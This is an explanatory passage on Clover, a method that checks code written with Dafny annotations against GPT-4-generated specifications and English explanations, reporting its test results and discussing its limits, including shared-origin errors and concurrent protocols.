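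Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but the annotations require only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. A program that returns the largest number satisfies them, so Dafny verifies it. But the annotations GPT-4 writes from the English explanation would also require the result to be in the list. Dafny can then determine that the two sets are not equivalent, and Clover rejects the program.

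The test used 60 textbook programs, each with four deliberately incorrect variants that Dafny alone would accept. With up to ten tries per comparison, Clover accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs and none of the 240 incorrect ones. Even if those variants were a random sample of realistic errors, a false-acceptance rate of about 1 percent could produce no acceptances in 240 cases. Clover also rejected nine of 33 programs from another collection, and six of the nine had real errors.

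Agreement among the three descriptions is weaker evidence if they share an origin. In one group of variants, Sun and colleagues weakened the annotations and the explanation together. Reconstructing the annotations from the explanation exposed only half the errors, and comparisons with the unchanged code had to catch the rest. If a model had also written the code from the weakened explanation, all three could have agreed. A designer who forgets to say that the bus should stay free when nobody needs it could get an explanation, a specification and an arbiter that are consistent with each other.

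Clover also requires that the explanation and annotations determine a single correct output for every input, which lets it compare two programs by running both on the same five inputs. A concurrent protocol usually permits many runs from the same starting state, so two correct lock managers may serve the same requests in different orders. To adapt the method to protocols, researchers would have to compare the sets of runs that two descriptions permit and decide which differences matter.
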